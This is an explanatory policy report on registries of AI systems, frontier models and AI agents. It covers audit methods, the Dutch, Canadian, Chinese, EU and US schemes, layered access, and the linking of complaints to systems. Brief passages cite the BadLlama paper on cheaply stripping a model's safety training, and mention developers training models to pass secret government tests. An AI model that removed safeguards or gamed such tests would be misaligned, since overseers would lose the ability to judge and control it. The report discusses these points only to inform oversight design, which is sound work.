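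News reports, complaints and court cases can show what a registry is missing by revealing AI systems that nobody had registered, as happened with Breda. If journalists exposed 20 systems in a year and only eight were registered at the time, the registry is missing many of the systems the public would want to know about. These cases are not a random sample, because reporters look for harm. They are therefore a poor guide to the registry's overall completeness, but a good test of whether it includes the systems that hurt people.

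### A yearly routine for an auditor

A direct search of a random sample of organisations gives the most reliable estimate, and the other methods are cheap enough to serve as checks on it. An auditor could do the following each year:

1. Choose a date, list the organisations covered and define which systems need an entry. Count experiments and internal tools separately, to avoid another misleading 5 per cent.
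2. Save a copy of the registry from that date, then remove duplicates and any entries that don't fit the definition.
3. Ask every organisation for a signed total for each category of system, with a nil return if it has none.
4. Pick organisations at random and search them thoroughly, using contracts, cloud bills, privacy assessments and interviews with staff. The searchers should not look at the registry until they have finished, or they will tend to find what is already in it. If they find 200 systems that need entries and 130 are registered, completeness is about 65 per cent, give or take seven points. The real margin is somewhat wider, because one organisation's systems are often all registered or all missing.
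5. Make a two-list estimate using an outside list with the same definition. Two people should judge the matches separately, and the auditor should calculate the total both with and without the doubtful ones. With fewer than about 20 matches, it is better to publish the overlap and no total.
6. Count the entries for a few systems that nearly every organisation uses, such as parking enforcement software in municipalities.
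7. Go through the year's news reports, court cases and upheld complaints, and note whether each system was in the registry on the day it became public.
8. Publish the estimates as ranges along with the definition, and send each organisation a list of its missing systems. Keep half of the sampled organisations for the following year, so that the auditor can tell whether a rise in the total comes from new systems or from old ones that the first search missed.

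## Making a registry useful to overseers

A registry can be nearly complete and still be of little use if it lacks the fields that overseers need or they can't read them in time. Take the council that reworked its benefits chatbot to recommend whether officials should approve claims. A regulator, an auditor, a claimant and a journalist could all look up its entry on the same day, each with a different question:

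| Overseer | Question | Fields | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Which councils run the leaking model, and who can switch it off? | Underlying model, supplier, status, contact, date last confirmed | One search across all entries, including restricted ones |
| Auditor | Did the council test the system before launch and fix what it found? | Launch date, assessments, test results, history of changes | Full documents and a right to inspect the system |
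| Claimant | Did a program influence my refusal, and how do I challenge it? | Decision affected, data used, the official's role, appeal procedure | A link in the decision letter to a page in plain language |
| Journalist | Which councils score claimants, and which have no entry? | Purpose, people affected, supplier, status | A download of all public entries, with old versions |

The regulator needs to search restricted entries without asking each council for permission. The claimant needs to reach one page without searching, since she has probably never heard of the program. The journalist wants a file of entries to sort and count, and a list of the councils that should have filed.

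No registry can fully explain a decision to the claimant. An entry might show her that the program looks at earnings, but not that it misread her March payslip. Compact's *Beyond transparency* questions the value of a general registry to people in her position, who mainly want to know why an organisation refused their request. This criticism is fair, but she can only ask how the program treated her case if she knows that the council uses it. The entry could also show her which data to check for mistakes.

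### What readers of the Dutch register wanted

The Dutch interior ministry commissioned ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), for which researchers interviewed 50 users and potential users of the Dutch Algorithm Register in 43 conversations in May and June 2023. Eight of the conversations were with regulators, four with citizens and two with journalists. The researchers watched people click through the site and counted how many raised each point.

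Eighteen people thought every entry should have contact details. Thirteen wanted to see the decision rules and find out how an algorithm had used their own data, and eight wanted decision letters to mention the algorithm involved. Twenty wondered whether a registry should list whole chains of decisions instead of algorithms. A claimant might wonder the same if one program scored her claim, another chose which official saw it, and each had its own entry.

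Small faults in the search also made the registry harder to use. A search for *parkeren*, Dutch for "to park", found nothing, while *parkeer* returned results. People with a complaint usually know which organisation they are dealing with but not what its algorithm is called, so some interviewees asked for an alphabetical list of organisations.

Twenty-seven of the 50 were pleased with the register as an initiative, but 28 thought it was not very useful so far. Thirty-one found its aims and audiences unclear and thought it was not succeeding at any of its possible aims. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper, reports that Rotterdam's auditors also could not tell whom their city's register was supposed to inform.

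Janssen (2023), in *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, found that 54.86 per cent of all fields were empty at the time. The field for a human rights impact assessment was empty in 88.89 per cent of entries. Janssen also tested whether dates, web addresses, email addresses and types of algorithm were correct, and reported that on average only about 15 per cent were.

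That last figure probably overstates how careless officials were, because it seems to count blanks as errors. Janssen's percentages fit a set of 117 entries, 13 with the web address field filled in and ten with a correct address. If both figures describe the same field, about three-quarters of the addresses officials entered were right, and the main problem was that they had left the field blank.

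The thesis is now mostly of historical interest. Das and Guha more recently found that the average Dutch entry was 84 per cent complete, though they counted a different set of fields. But overseers won't necessarily find answers to their questions in fuller entries, and later interviews suggest that many entries still lacked them.

For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, from public bodies that publish entries and from the oversight authorities and watchdog groups that might use them. The authorities and watchdogs did not find the registers useful, and public bodies were selective about what they disclosed. She nevertheless thought registration might benefit those bodies by disciplining how they use algorithms. The 27 interviews let her explore people's reasons in depth, but not measure how many Dutch overseers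 share them.

### Canada's first federal register

Canada published its first federal AI register on 28 November 2025. Officials assembled it from existing records. The Government of Canada lists five sources: algorithmic impact assessments, access to information requests, answers to parliamentary questions, descriptions of the personal data that institutions hold, and an inventory of government services. Departments and agencies then validated the data, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register covered 409 systems at 42 institutions, from early research to tools in daily use.

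Compiling the register this way probably limited its fields to what the older records contained. An answer to an MP may include the name of a system and its supplier but not how staff check its output. The register also leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as virtual assistants and spell checkers, so, like Germany's MaKI, it can miss a model inside an ordinary office program.

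Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 entries and sorted their contents under three headings: the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and officials' exercise of judgement. The entries mostly describe technical capabilities and expected efficiency gains. They rarely explain how staff are trained, how uncertain a system's output is or what officials do when they disagree with it. About a quarter don't specify what data the system uses.

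Government employees are the intended users of 86.3 per cent of the systems, but a tool for employees can have serious effects on other people. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a traveller whom officers keep stopping can't tell from it whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically leads to a search. A separate field for the people a system affects would make such cases easier to find.

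The sorting required considerable interpretation. One researcher coded the entries first and discussed the codes with the other three, and they did not calculate how often independent coders would agree. Another team might see an entry that "plays down" uncertainty as merely short. But anyone who reads the SSAName3 entry can confirm that it contains nothing about officers' reviews.

Das and colleagues also found few completed algorithmic impact assessments in the register, although federal rules require departments to assess automated decision systems and publish the results. In a separate count they cite, only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. Some of the 303 may not have needed one, so the figure doesn't show how many departments broke the rules. But a reader who wants to know how a tool might cause harm will usually find no assessment.

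Their most prominent example of a missing system is Chinook, which immigration officers use to process applications for visas and for study and work permits. The register has no entry under that name. The immigration department has described Chinook as a spreadsheet-based tool without AI, which would explain its absence. But how the tool presented a refused applicant's file matters more to her than whether it counts as AI.

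In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa was more forgiving of the gaps because the government had released the data as a rough first version to prompt discussion. She suggested linking each entry to any published assessments and, where an assessment is confidential, at least recording that it exists and when the department last updated it. This would take very little work, and auditors would know what to ask for. She also wanted to know at what point a human checks the output, whether systems reduce backlogs or generate complaints, and how often departments must update their entries.

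Scassa offered a sensible way to handle general-purpose chatbots too. An official who uses one to translate a single email might not need to report it, but a tribunal that routinely uses one to summarise evidence should, even if the software is identical. It matters to a person before the tribunal whether the judges read her evidence or only a summary of it.

An online consultation from January to March 2026 asked people which improvements to content and features they wanted in the next version, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The plan commits the government to publishing information on how models were trained and how departments check quality, measure success and deal with bias. Scassa's description of the first version mentions no fields for model training, quality checks or bias, so the government will have to ask departments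 for information that the older records probably don't contain. In June 2026 the government reported that a draft of the second version was on schedule for publication by the end of the year.

### Harmless entries and the appearance of accountability

Cath and Jansen criticised the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers for listing mostly uncontroversial uses, which implies that a registry may be harmful as well as inadequate. Das and colleagues extend this criticism, arguing that partial disclosure can create an appearance of accountability without giving anyone a way to challenge a decision. A minister who faces questions about fraud detection can point to a public list of chatbots and parking software. When MPs asked which AI the government used, British ministers similarly referred them to a repository that leaves out most internal tools.

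There is good evidence that public bodies still tend to register their less sensitive systems first. In a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the ministries responsible for justice and for asylum reported 32 algorithms and AI systems that they had to publish. They had published 14 of these and, over the same period, 18 others from the category of least concern, which made up more than half of their entries. They planned to publish the remaining 18 required systems by the end of 2025. The ministries may have registered minor tools first because those entries need less legal clearance, but anyone who browsed the register that year would have got a misleading picture of their work.

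Open State (2024), a Dutch transparency group, estimated in December 2024 that only 2 per cent of the government's impactful algorithms were in the register. That estimate relies on a guess at the total number of such algorithms, so it could easily be far off. Open State also reported that ministries accounted for only 4 per cent of the register's entries, which doesn't depend on the guess. Ministries run some of the systems with the greatest power over people, including those for asylum and criminal justice.

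Registries now include sensitive uses as well as harmless ones. Scassa counted 13 policing entries in the Dutch register, including facial recognition and predictive policing, which Cath and Jansen had found missing from the two cities' lists. Canada's register includes SSAName3. The criticism that registries avoid sensitive systems is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, though the entries for those systems may still omit what an overseer most needs.

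It is much less clear whether registries give people a false sense of security. Das and colleagues studied the text of the entries, not the people who read them. ICTU asked 50 readers, and they were not easily reassured. Of these, 24 worried about how few algorithms the register contained, and 18 about blanks in fields such as legal basis and contact details. British MPs also kept asking questions after being given a link to the repository. But most of the readers ICTU asked were professionals, and a citizen who glances at a government website may be less suspicious.

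Defenders of registries usually argue that filing an entry makes officials examine their own systems. Nieuwenhuizen's interviews support this, but officials who have spent weeks on an entry have some reason to call the work worthwhile. The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) says public bodies have become more aware of the issues and more mature in their use of algorithms since the register opened. It attributes this partly to other causes, including a human rights assessment, a guide to the rules on algorithms and the EU AI Act.

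Registration evidently doesn't guarantee self-examination. Tilburg had 13 entries in the register but had never written an impact assessment for the fraud and risk-scoring algorithms it left out. Bits of Freedom (2025) found more generally that municipalities' assessments were sometimes missing or too limited. If registration disciplines officials, at least some systems should fail their own organisation's scrutiny. A better test would compare how many assessments public bodies wrote, how many systems they changed and how many they switched off, before and after they filed.

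A stronger defence is that even a basic list has value. Researchers could point out Chinook's absence only because Canada had published a list to check. A register also makes it easier for officials to find existing tools before they pay for new ones. Several Canadian departments have already adopted or adapted one such tool, CANChat, a chatbot from the federal broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. A list can be useful in these ways without being complete, provided that its title and introduction make clear what it leaves out.

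Some governments also hope that registries will increase public trust. The Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well British records increase people's understanding of algorithmic tools and their trust in the government's use of them. Its progress report gives no results, but describes an analysis of the published records, which could show whether they are clear. To learn whether the records affect trust, researchers would have to ask people, ideally comparing those who had read a record with those who had not.

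Rising public trust would be a poor measure of how well a registry serves overseers. An accurate record of a badly tested tool ought to lower trust in that tool. If the department then fixes the tool, the record has been useful, even if a survey taken before the fix shows that the public thinks worse of the government.

### Three layers of access

Publishing everything would sometimes help people to cheat or attack a system, while keeping whole entries secret would leave most overseers with nothing. Layered access divides the information about each system according to who may read it. For the council that uses its chatbot to recommend decisions, the layers might contain:

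- **Public summary:** the purpose, the people affected, the kinds of data used, the underlying model, the official's role, the appeal procedure, a contact, and a dated list of assessments.
- **Regulator's file:** the full assessments, test results, the history of model changes, the relevant parts of the supplier's contract, incident reports and an out-of-hours phone number.
- **Restricted annex:** known security weaknesses and the exact thresholds that trigger a fraud investigation, open only to named inspectors, with a log of who has read it.

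*The map is not the territory* proposes something similar for the public layer. It treats a register as a map that leads readers to fuller documents elsewhere in the organisation, so an entry needn't contain everything. Its example is Avola, a program that applies Rotterdam's welfare rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. A claimant could read a paragraph about Avola while her lawyer followed a link to the rules. Links only help readers who are allowed to open the documents, so each one should state who has access and how to request it.

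Deciding what belongs in the annex is difficult. Suppose a council investigates any benefit claim that scores eight points or more. If it published the points and the threshold, a dishonest claimant could arrange her answers to score seven. If it published only that a scoring system exists and looks at earnings and changes of address, she would learn much less, and an honest claimant could still check whether the council had the right address for her.

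Dutch authorities already make compromises of this kind. The competition and consumer regulator, ACM, rewords sensitive details about its own algorithms and describes some only in broad terms, according to NL Digital Government. The justice ministries keep an internal record of systems whose details they can't publish, but this is a weak safeguard if nobody outside the ministries knows what is in it. The EU database's non-public section for policing and migration has short entries, but it is somewhat better because certain national authorities can read it.

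Organisations will be tempted to put anything embarrassing in the restricted layers. The public summary should therefore mark every withheld field, with a reason and a date for reviewing the decision. A regulator or auditor should be able to overrule that decision. If a system's existence is secret, the registry can still publish how many such systems each ministry has. A parliamentary committee could then ask why a ministry's number had doubled, without learning anything that would help a criminal.

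Bits of Freedom wants Dutch municipalities to publish their impact assessments and is not convinced that this would reveal sensitive information. That seems right for most systems. An assessment of a chatbot or a permit tool is unlikely to help anyone cheat, and a council can black out the few lines that might. The restricted annex should hold those lines, and should hold a whole assessment only in rare cases.

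The regulator's access has to be in place before an emergency. If a model starts leaking documents on a Friday evening, a regulator who must apply to 40 councils for passwords will not have full access until after the weekend. But a file that gathers security details from many organisations is an attractive target for hackers, and this problem is more serious for files on the most capable AI models. Councils could keep the restricted annex on their own systems and tell the central registry only where it is and who can open it.

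### Checking whether entries are true

The Dutch interior ministry's team checked every submission in 2023, Janssen reports, but at least one contradictory entry got through. It answered "no" when asked if the algorithm used the national register of citizens, but the explanation beside that answer described how the algorithm used the register. Software could easily flag many such mistakes, along with dead links, expired dates and email addresses that bounce.

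Software can't check whether a plausible entry is true. Many public bodies write that an official reviews each recommendation, but Janssen points out that outsiders have great difficulty verifying this. The official might study every case or simply click "accept". Nineteen of ICTU's interviewees also worried about the quality of fields that organisations fill in themselves, including their own estimates of risk.

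An inspector could test the claim about human review by having past cases decided again. Suppose officials at the council accept 990 of every 1,000 recommendations. The program may be excellent, or the officials may not be reading the cases. The inspector picks 200 past cases at random, hides the recommendations and asks experienced officials to decide them. If these officials disagree with the program in only two or three cases, the high acceptance rate is reasonable. If they disagree in 30, the original officials were probably approving recommendations without much thought.

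Officials disagree with one another as well as with the program, so two of them should decide each case independently. If the two differ in 25 of 200 cases, 30 disagreements with the program are not very alarming. If they differ in only five, the program or the review has a problem that the registry entry does not show.

Inspecting a system takes days, so inspectors could not check every entry. They should concentrate on systems that influence decisions about people, and add a random selection of entries marked as low-risk so that public bodies can't avoid inspection by choosing that label. The inspectors should work for an audit office or regulator that has no stake in the registry looking good, and they need the legal right to see case files.

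Readers should be able to see the results of inspections. An entry could give the date of the last inspection, the body that carried it out and a sentence on what it found. Uninspected entries should be labelled as such, because readers tend to assume that a government has checked what it publishes.

### Complaints and incidents

Complaints can reveal problems that no inspector thought to look for, but they often don't reach anyone who could connect them to a system. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reported in its *Rapportage AI algoritmerisicos Nederland najaar 2023* (2023) that only a few regulators were receiving reports of incidents involving algorithms. It suggested that this was likely because people often can't see what part an algorithm played and organisations have few duties to report. For example, a person who doesn't know that a program scored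 her claim will complain about the council's decision, and nobody will record the complaint as a problem with the program.

A registry's entry numbers can link complaints about the same AI system. A council could print the number for its benefits system in every decision letter. The claimant would copy it onto her complaint, or an online form would fill it in for her. The ombudsman could then group complaints by system and, through the product number, by supplier. If three councils each receive four complaints about the same chatbot, none may see a pattern, but someone who sees all 12 may notice that each concerns a claimant with two jobs.

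The link should also work in the other direction. When one council reports a serious fault, the other 39 could get the same kind of notice they would get for a withdrawn product. The public note on each entry should not imply that every council has been affected. The note also needs a date and an outcome, or an old, disproved complaint will stay attached to the system for years.

Raw counts of complaints would be misleading. A system with 12 complaints from 60,000 decisions has a rate of 0.02 per cent, while one with four complaints from 800 decisions has a rate of 0.5 per cent, 25 times as high. Each entry therefore needs to include roughly how many decisions the system makes per year. Even the rate is a poor guide if one council tells people about its system and another doesn't, because the more open council will receive more complaints.

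Canada is considering its register separately from incident tracking. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) announced a consultation, open from July to September 2026, whose topics included how to track serious AI incidents. If the two efforts use different names and numbers for the same systems, somebody will later have to match them by hand, which would take far more work than agreeing on one identifier now.

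### Using entries to act

Journalists and campaigners have used registries to start investigations, as FedScoop did in the United States and Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands. In both cases, gaps in the registry were as useful as the entries for deciding what to ask next. Gaps are less useful to a regulator, because it has to reach every affected organisation quickly.

A government can find out whether its registry would help in an emergency by running a drill. Twice a year, the regulator picks a model or product without warning and tries to list every public body that uses it, with a contact who answers. It records how many it finds after an hour, a day and a week. Suppose 40 councils use the product, and the regulator finds 28 of them in the first hour. Phone calls to the supplier identify another nine the next day, and a search of invoices finds the last three a week later. The registry's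 managers then have 12 failures to investigate, which might include an entry that named only the cloud company or a contact who had retired.

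## Registries for frontier models and AI agents

The regulator in that drill starts with a model and has to find the organisations that use it. An official registry of models would help if it listed each model's versions and an emergency contact at the developer. Researchers have proposed such registries for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by late 2026 a few governments had built parts of one. Companies and standards groups have also started directories of AI agents, mostly to help agents and tools find one another.

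### Two proposals for a national model registry

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wrote four months after the release of GPT-4, when governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They wanted developers to describe each large model to the government in confidence. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in detail. Hadfield co-wrote that proposal too, and the two differ mainly in how much they specify:

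| | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Developers of large generative models | Developers of frontier models, and of some specialised ones |
| Threshold | Near or slightly above GPT-4 | Any one of four measures |
| Fields | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | Those, plus contacts, status, security, test results, uses and monitoring |
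| Who may read entries | Government officials | Approved officials; the public can check only whether a model is registered |
| Penalties for developers | De-registration at least, for poor or deceptive filings | Fines, daily or as a share of turnover |
| Duty on customers | No use of unregistered models | The same, with fines |

McKernon and colleagues would have a developer register a model before the public gets access to it. As an example, they suggest that a model should qualify if it meets any of these conditions:

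- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- its training data had at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words
- it uses at least 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while running
- its training took at least 10²³ operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a dangerous subject or has proved able to make harm in that area easier. The subjects include biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that copies itself.

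Both proposals rely on customers to enforce the rule. A phone maker that could be fined for using an unregistered model in its phones would ask the developer for proof of registration, much as medical journals ask for a trial's registration number. McKernon and colleagues would give each model an identifier and a public page that customers could look up.

Their entry has an emergency contact and a status field that can show a model as recalled, both of which the regulator with the leaking model would need. A list of major clients is only optional, so the regulator could find out within minutes who built the model but would still not know which councils use it.

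A registry also needs a rule for when a new version requires a new entry. GPT-3 was a group of eight models when OpenAI first described it and later grew to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let developers register such a family together. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by, for example, 20 per cent in size, computing power, training data or a dangerous capability. The same would apply if it came out a set time after the first registration, such as three years. Otherwise, the developer would only report the version's name.

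Under this rule, a developer could double the computing power used without triggering a full submission, by releasing four new versions within the time limit, each using 19 per cent more than the one before. Comparing each version with the last one the developer fully described would prevent this.

### Objections to a model registry

The objection that registration is burdensome is weak for the largest developers, because they already hold nearly all the information and McKernon and colleagues ask them to confirm it only twice a year. The objection is stronger for a start-up that trains a small biology model and qualifies under the 10²³ rule, because it may have no compliance staff.

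Developers fear that a leak would reveal their methods to competitors, so both proposals keep registry entries confidential. But outsiders have found many of the omissions in public-sector registries, and a journalist who can see only that a model is registered can't tell whether its entry is accurate and complete. Model names, release dates and a contact at the developer are mostly public already, so a registry could publish them at little risk.

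Thresholds also go out of date. A threshold set near GPT-4's abilities in 2023 would now cover many models that anyone can download, and one based on computing power misses models that are trained more efficiently. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with a tenth of the computing power after about 27 months, and would not have to register the new model under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. McKernon and colleagues reply that governments should keep revising the thresholds and rely on capability tests once these are good enough. This works only if the registry's managers can change a threshold without waiting for a new law.

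The most serious objection is that registration leads to licensing, in which a government decides who may release a model. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but list licensing among the policies it could support. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundational step towards licensing where policymakers see a need for it.

Registration and licensing are closer than either proposal suggests. If using an unregistered model is illegal, a government that removes a model from the registry has banned it. The remaining difference is the grounds for a ban. Hadfield and colleagues would remove a model if its developer had filed a deceptive or inadequate description, while a licensing authority could also refuse one it considered dangerous. A registration law should therefore list the grounds for removal and let the developer appeal.

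### China's filing system

China has the largest working system. It covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means AI services offered to the public. The regulator's first public batch of algorithm filings, in August 2022, contained 30 entries (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). By November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 filings from 3,787 organisations, 76 per cent of which had filed only one. The five organisations with the most filings, led by Tencent and ByteDance, accounted for 105, less than 2 per cent of the total.

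Generative AI has a second filing process with two layers. Developers and other providers file their services with the national regulator, working with its local offices. If an app merely calls a model that has already been filed, its operator registers it with the local office. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) give the running totals:

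| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The number of apps more than doubled in ten months, while the number of filed services grew by two-thirds. Beijing's office alone announced another 106 apps on 19 November, in 网信北京's *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026). Adding these totals to the 5,822 algorithms could count some products twice, because the same product may need both kinds of filing. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* also treats the registry as several datasets, organised by type of service and regulatory concern.

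In the unpublished part of a filing, companies report the product's number of monthly users and complete a self-assessment form for their type of algorithm. For large models, they add lists of blocked keywords and the questions they used for testing. These fields reflect the government's interest in controlling what AI tells people, so other countries would not want to copy the whole form.

Until recently, outsiders had to download and combine Word documents to search the filings. On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a single website for filings on algorithms, generative AI, synthetic media and blockchain, replacing separate ones (*关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告*, 2026). Anyone can now search by company, filing name or filing number, according to IT之家's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026).

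Apps must also display the name and filing number of the model they use. The EU's database of high-risk systems lacks this link between a deployment and its model. The display lets a user trace an app to its model, but a regulator who starts with the model needs a list of every app that calls it. The local offices are best placed to compile that list.

China and the UK also have different rules for reporting changes. Chinese companies have ten working days to report a change. In the UK, each department judges whether a change is big enough to report, and there is no fixed deadline. Pi and colleagues found that a police tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse still had its 2022 entry in 2025. The promised impact assessment was missing, and the fact that the police had put the tool on hold appeared only in other sources. A deadline lets a regulator identify late filings, but it doesn't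 guarantee accurate entries, and there is no comparable check on Chinese ones.

### Lists and reports in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act provides for a small central registry of models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure McKernon and colleagues suggest. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The Commission can also designate other models, and it must publish a list of all models with systemic risk. Developers keep the detailed technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

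This list isn't linked to the EU's database of high-risk systems, so the Commission could have an accurate entry for a faulty model and thousands of entries for systems but still be unable to tell which of those systems run on the model.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No model had reached that level when Convergence Analysis, which published McKernon and colleagues' proposal, reviewed the rules in 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

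In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request.

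These events weaken the objection that registration leads to licensing, because the government restricted models without a registry. They also show why published rules matter. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details of how the framework works. Officials have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them, but hiding which models the framework covers or what happens when a model fails is much harder to justify.

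California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on their own websites before releasing a new model or a substantially modified one. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

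| Scheme | Official list of models | What else the authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, with a separate list of apps | Self-assessments, test materials, changes |
| EU | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Documentation on request, serious incidents |
| US federal framework | None published | Early access to models |
| California | No | Incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments |
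| New York | No duty to list each model | Incident reports |

Disclosure in California is scattered, but there are so few places to look that a researcher could probably index the published reports in a day. A registry is harder to replace for incident reports, because officials need to know which model and version each report concerns. If developers in both states used identifiers from a shared model registry, officials could see whether two reports describe the same fault.

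### Few developers and many deployers

Central filing suits frontier developers because there are so few of them. McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only a handful of companies could build frontier models, and although there are more now, the list would still fit on one page. Major public releases make the news, so an official could easily tell if one was missing from the registry. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to find, because outsiders may not know they exist and a duty to register before public release doesn't cover them.

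None of this helps with deployers. The filings that Pi and colleagues counted came from thousands of organisations, most with a single algorithm, and China's rules don't cover companies that use AI only internally. The Dutch municipalities with no entries and the Australian agencies that appeared on one list but not another are better guides to what would happen if every hospital, bank and council had to name its models. A model registry would make filing easier, because staff could pick a model from an official list, but it would not give deployers a reason to file.

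### Downloaded copies, altered copies and silent updates

A registry can list a downloadable model, but the developer can't tell who runs it. A developer can block access to a faulty model on its own servers until it has a fix, but nobody can do that for copies on thousands of other computers. Deployment registries matter most for downloadable models, because there may be no customer account or invoice to search.

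Altered copies are even harder to track. The 2023 paper *BadLlama* describes removing the safety training from one of Meta's downloadable models for less than $200. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that alters a general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This threshold spares thousands of small firms from filing, but alterations as cheap as the one in *BadLlama* fall far below it. McKernon and colleagues' 20 per cent rule also misses them, because removing a safeguard doesn't make a model larger.

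A registry could store a fingerprint of each downloadable model, a short code calculated from its files. The code identifies an exact copy but changes completely if anyone alters or compresses the model. Entries for altered copies therefore need a "derived from" field, so that a search for the original also returns the altered versions. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards for a bad purpose won't fill in the field, but a hospital that has adapted the model to its own records has little reason to hide it.

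Developers can silently update models that run on their own servers. If a council connects its chatbot to a name that always points to the latest version, the developer can change the model without the council doing anything. If that happens once a month on average and the developer checks its registry entry only twice a year, the formula used earlier for stale entries shows that the entry will be out of date 83 per cent of the time on average. Developers should give every version a dated name and send each change to the registry automatically. A council's entry could then name the connection it uses, and the registry could match that connection to the version in use on any day.

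### Registries for AI agents

Agents can run in too many short-lived copies for a registry to list each one. An official might start 200 copies of an agent in the morning to sort a backlog of letters, and close them all by lunchtime. A registry can instead list the setup they share: the model, the instructions, the accounts and tools they can use, what they may do without asking, and the person responsible. Each copy then needs only an identifier in the organisation's logs. If a copy changes a claimant's bank details by mistake, an investigator can use the identifier to find the setup and the person responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) argues for shared systems that tie an agent's actions to a person or organisation in this way.

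Most agent directories from companies and standards groups have a different purpose, which is to help software find a service. One approach is the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now runs. Under it, an agent's operator publishes an "agent card" at a standard address on its own website, giving the agent's name, skills and login method. Without a shared index, other software has to know which website to check.

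The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools, has had an official registry since September 2025. It lists the tools, not the agents that use them. Other registries can copy entries from this central list and add ratings or security checks. In contrast, *Beyond DNS* (Raskar et al., 2025), a paper from the NANDA project that began at MIT, describes a small index whose records point to signed descriptions of agents, which operators or their companies keep elsewhere. An operator can update a description without changing the index.

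Some companies also keep private directories. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own identity in an employer's account system, so administrators can see its permissions and withdraw them.

| Type of registry | What it can verify | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Which website published the card, and whether anyone altered a signed one | Whether the agent does what the card describes |
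| Model Context Protocol registry | That the publisher controls the account or web domain in the tool's name | Whether the tool is safe |
| NANDA-style index | Who signed a description and who vouched for it | Whether they checked properly |
| Company directory | What an agent can access in the company's own systems | Agents that staff run elsewhere |

A valid signature proves only who wrote an entry, so a fraudster can sign a false one. Directories have an advantage over official registries because operators looking for customers want to be listed. A council has no such incentive to list an agent that sorts benefit claims internally, although a regulator would care much more about that agent than about one that books restaurant tables.

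Governments can't rely on commercial directories of AI agents for oversight, but they can reuse parts of them. A company's directory would hold the full entry and send a regulator's index only the agent's identifier, owner, model, types of permission and emergency contact. A sensible threshold for listing an agent would be what it can do unsupervised, such as spend money, change official records or write to the public. Permissions are also easy to keep current because the system that grants them already records them. Only an inspection can establish whether an official really reads an agent's proposals before approving them.

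### One confidential file or many

A single government database of everything McKernon and colleagues want registered would contain test results, security arrangements and successful attempts to bypass safeguards for all frontier models. They acknowledge the risk of theft, citing the 22.1 million records stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015. Partly for this reason, they would leave out hardware details, and Hadfield and colleagues would leave the models themselves with their developers.

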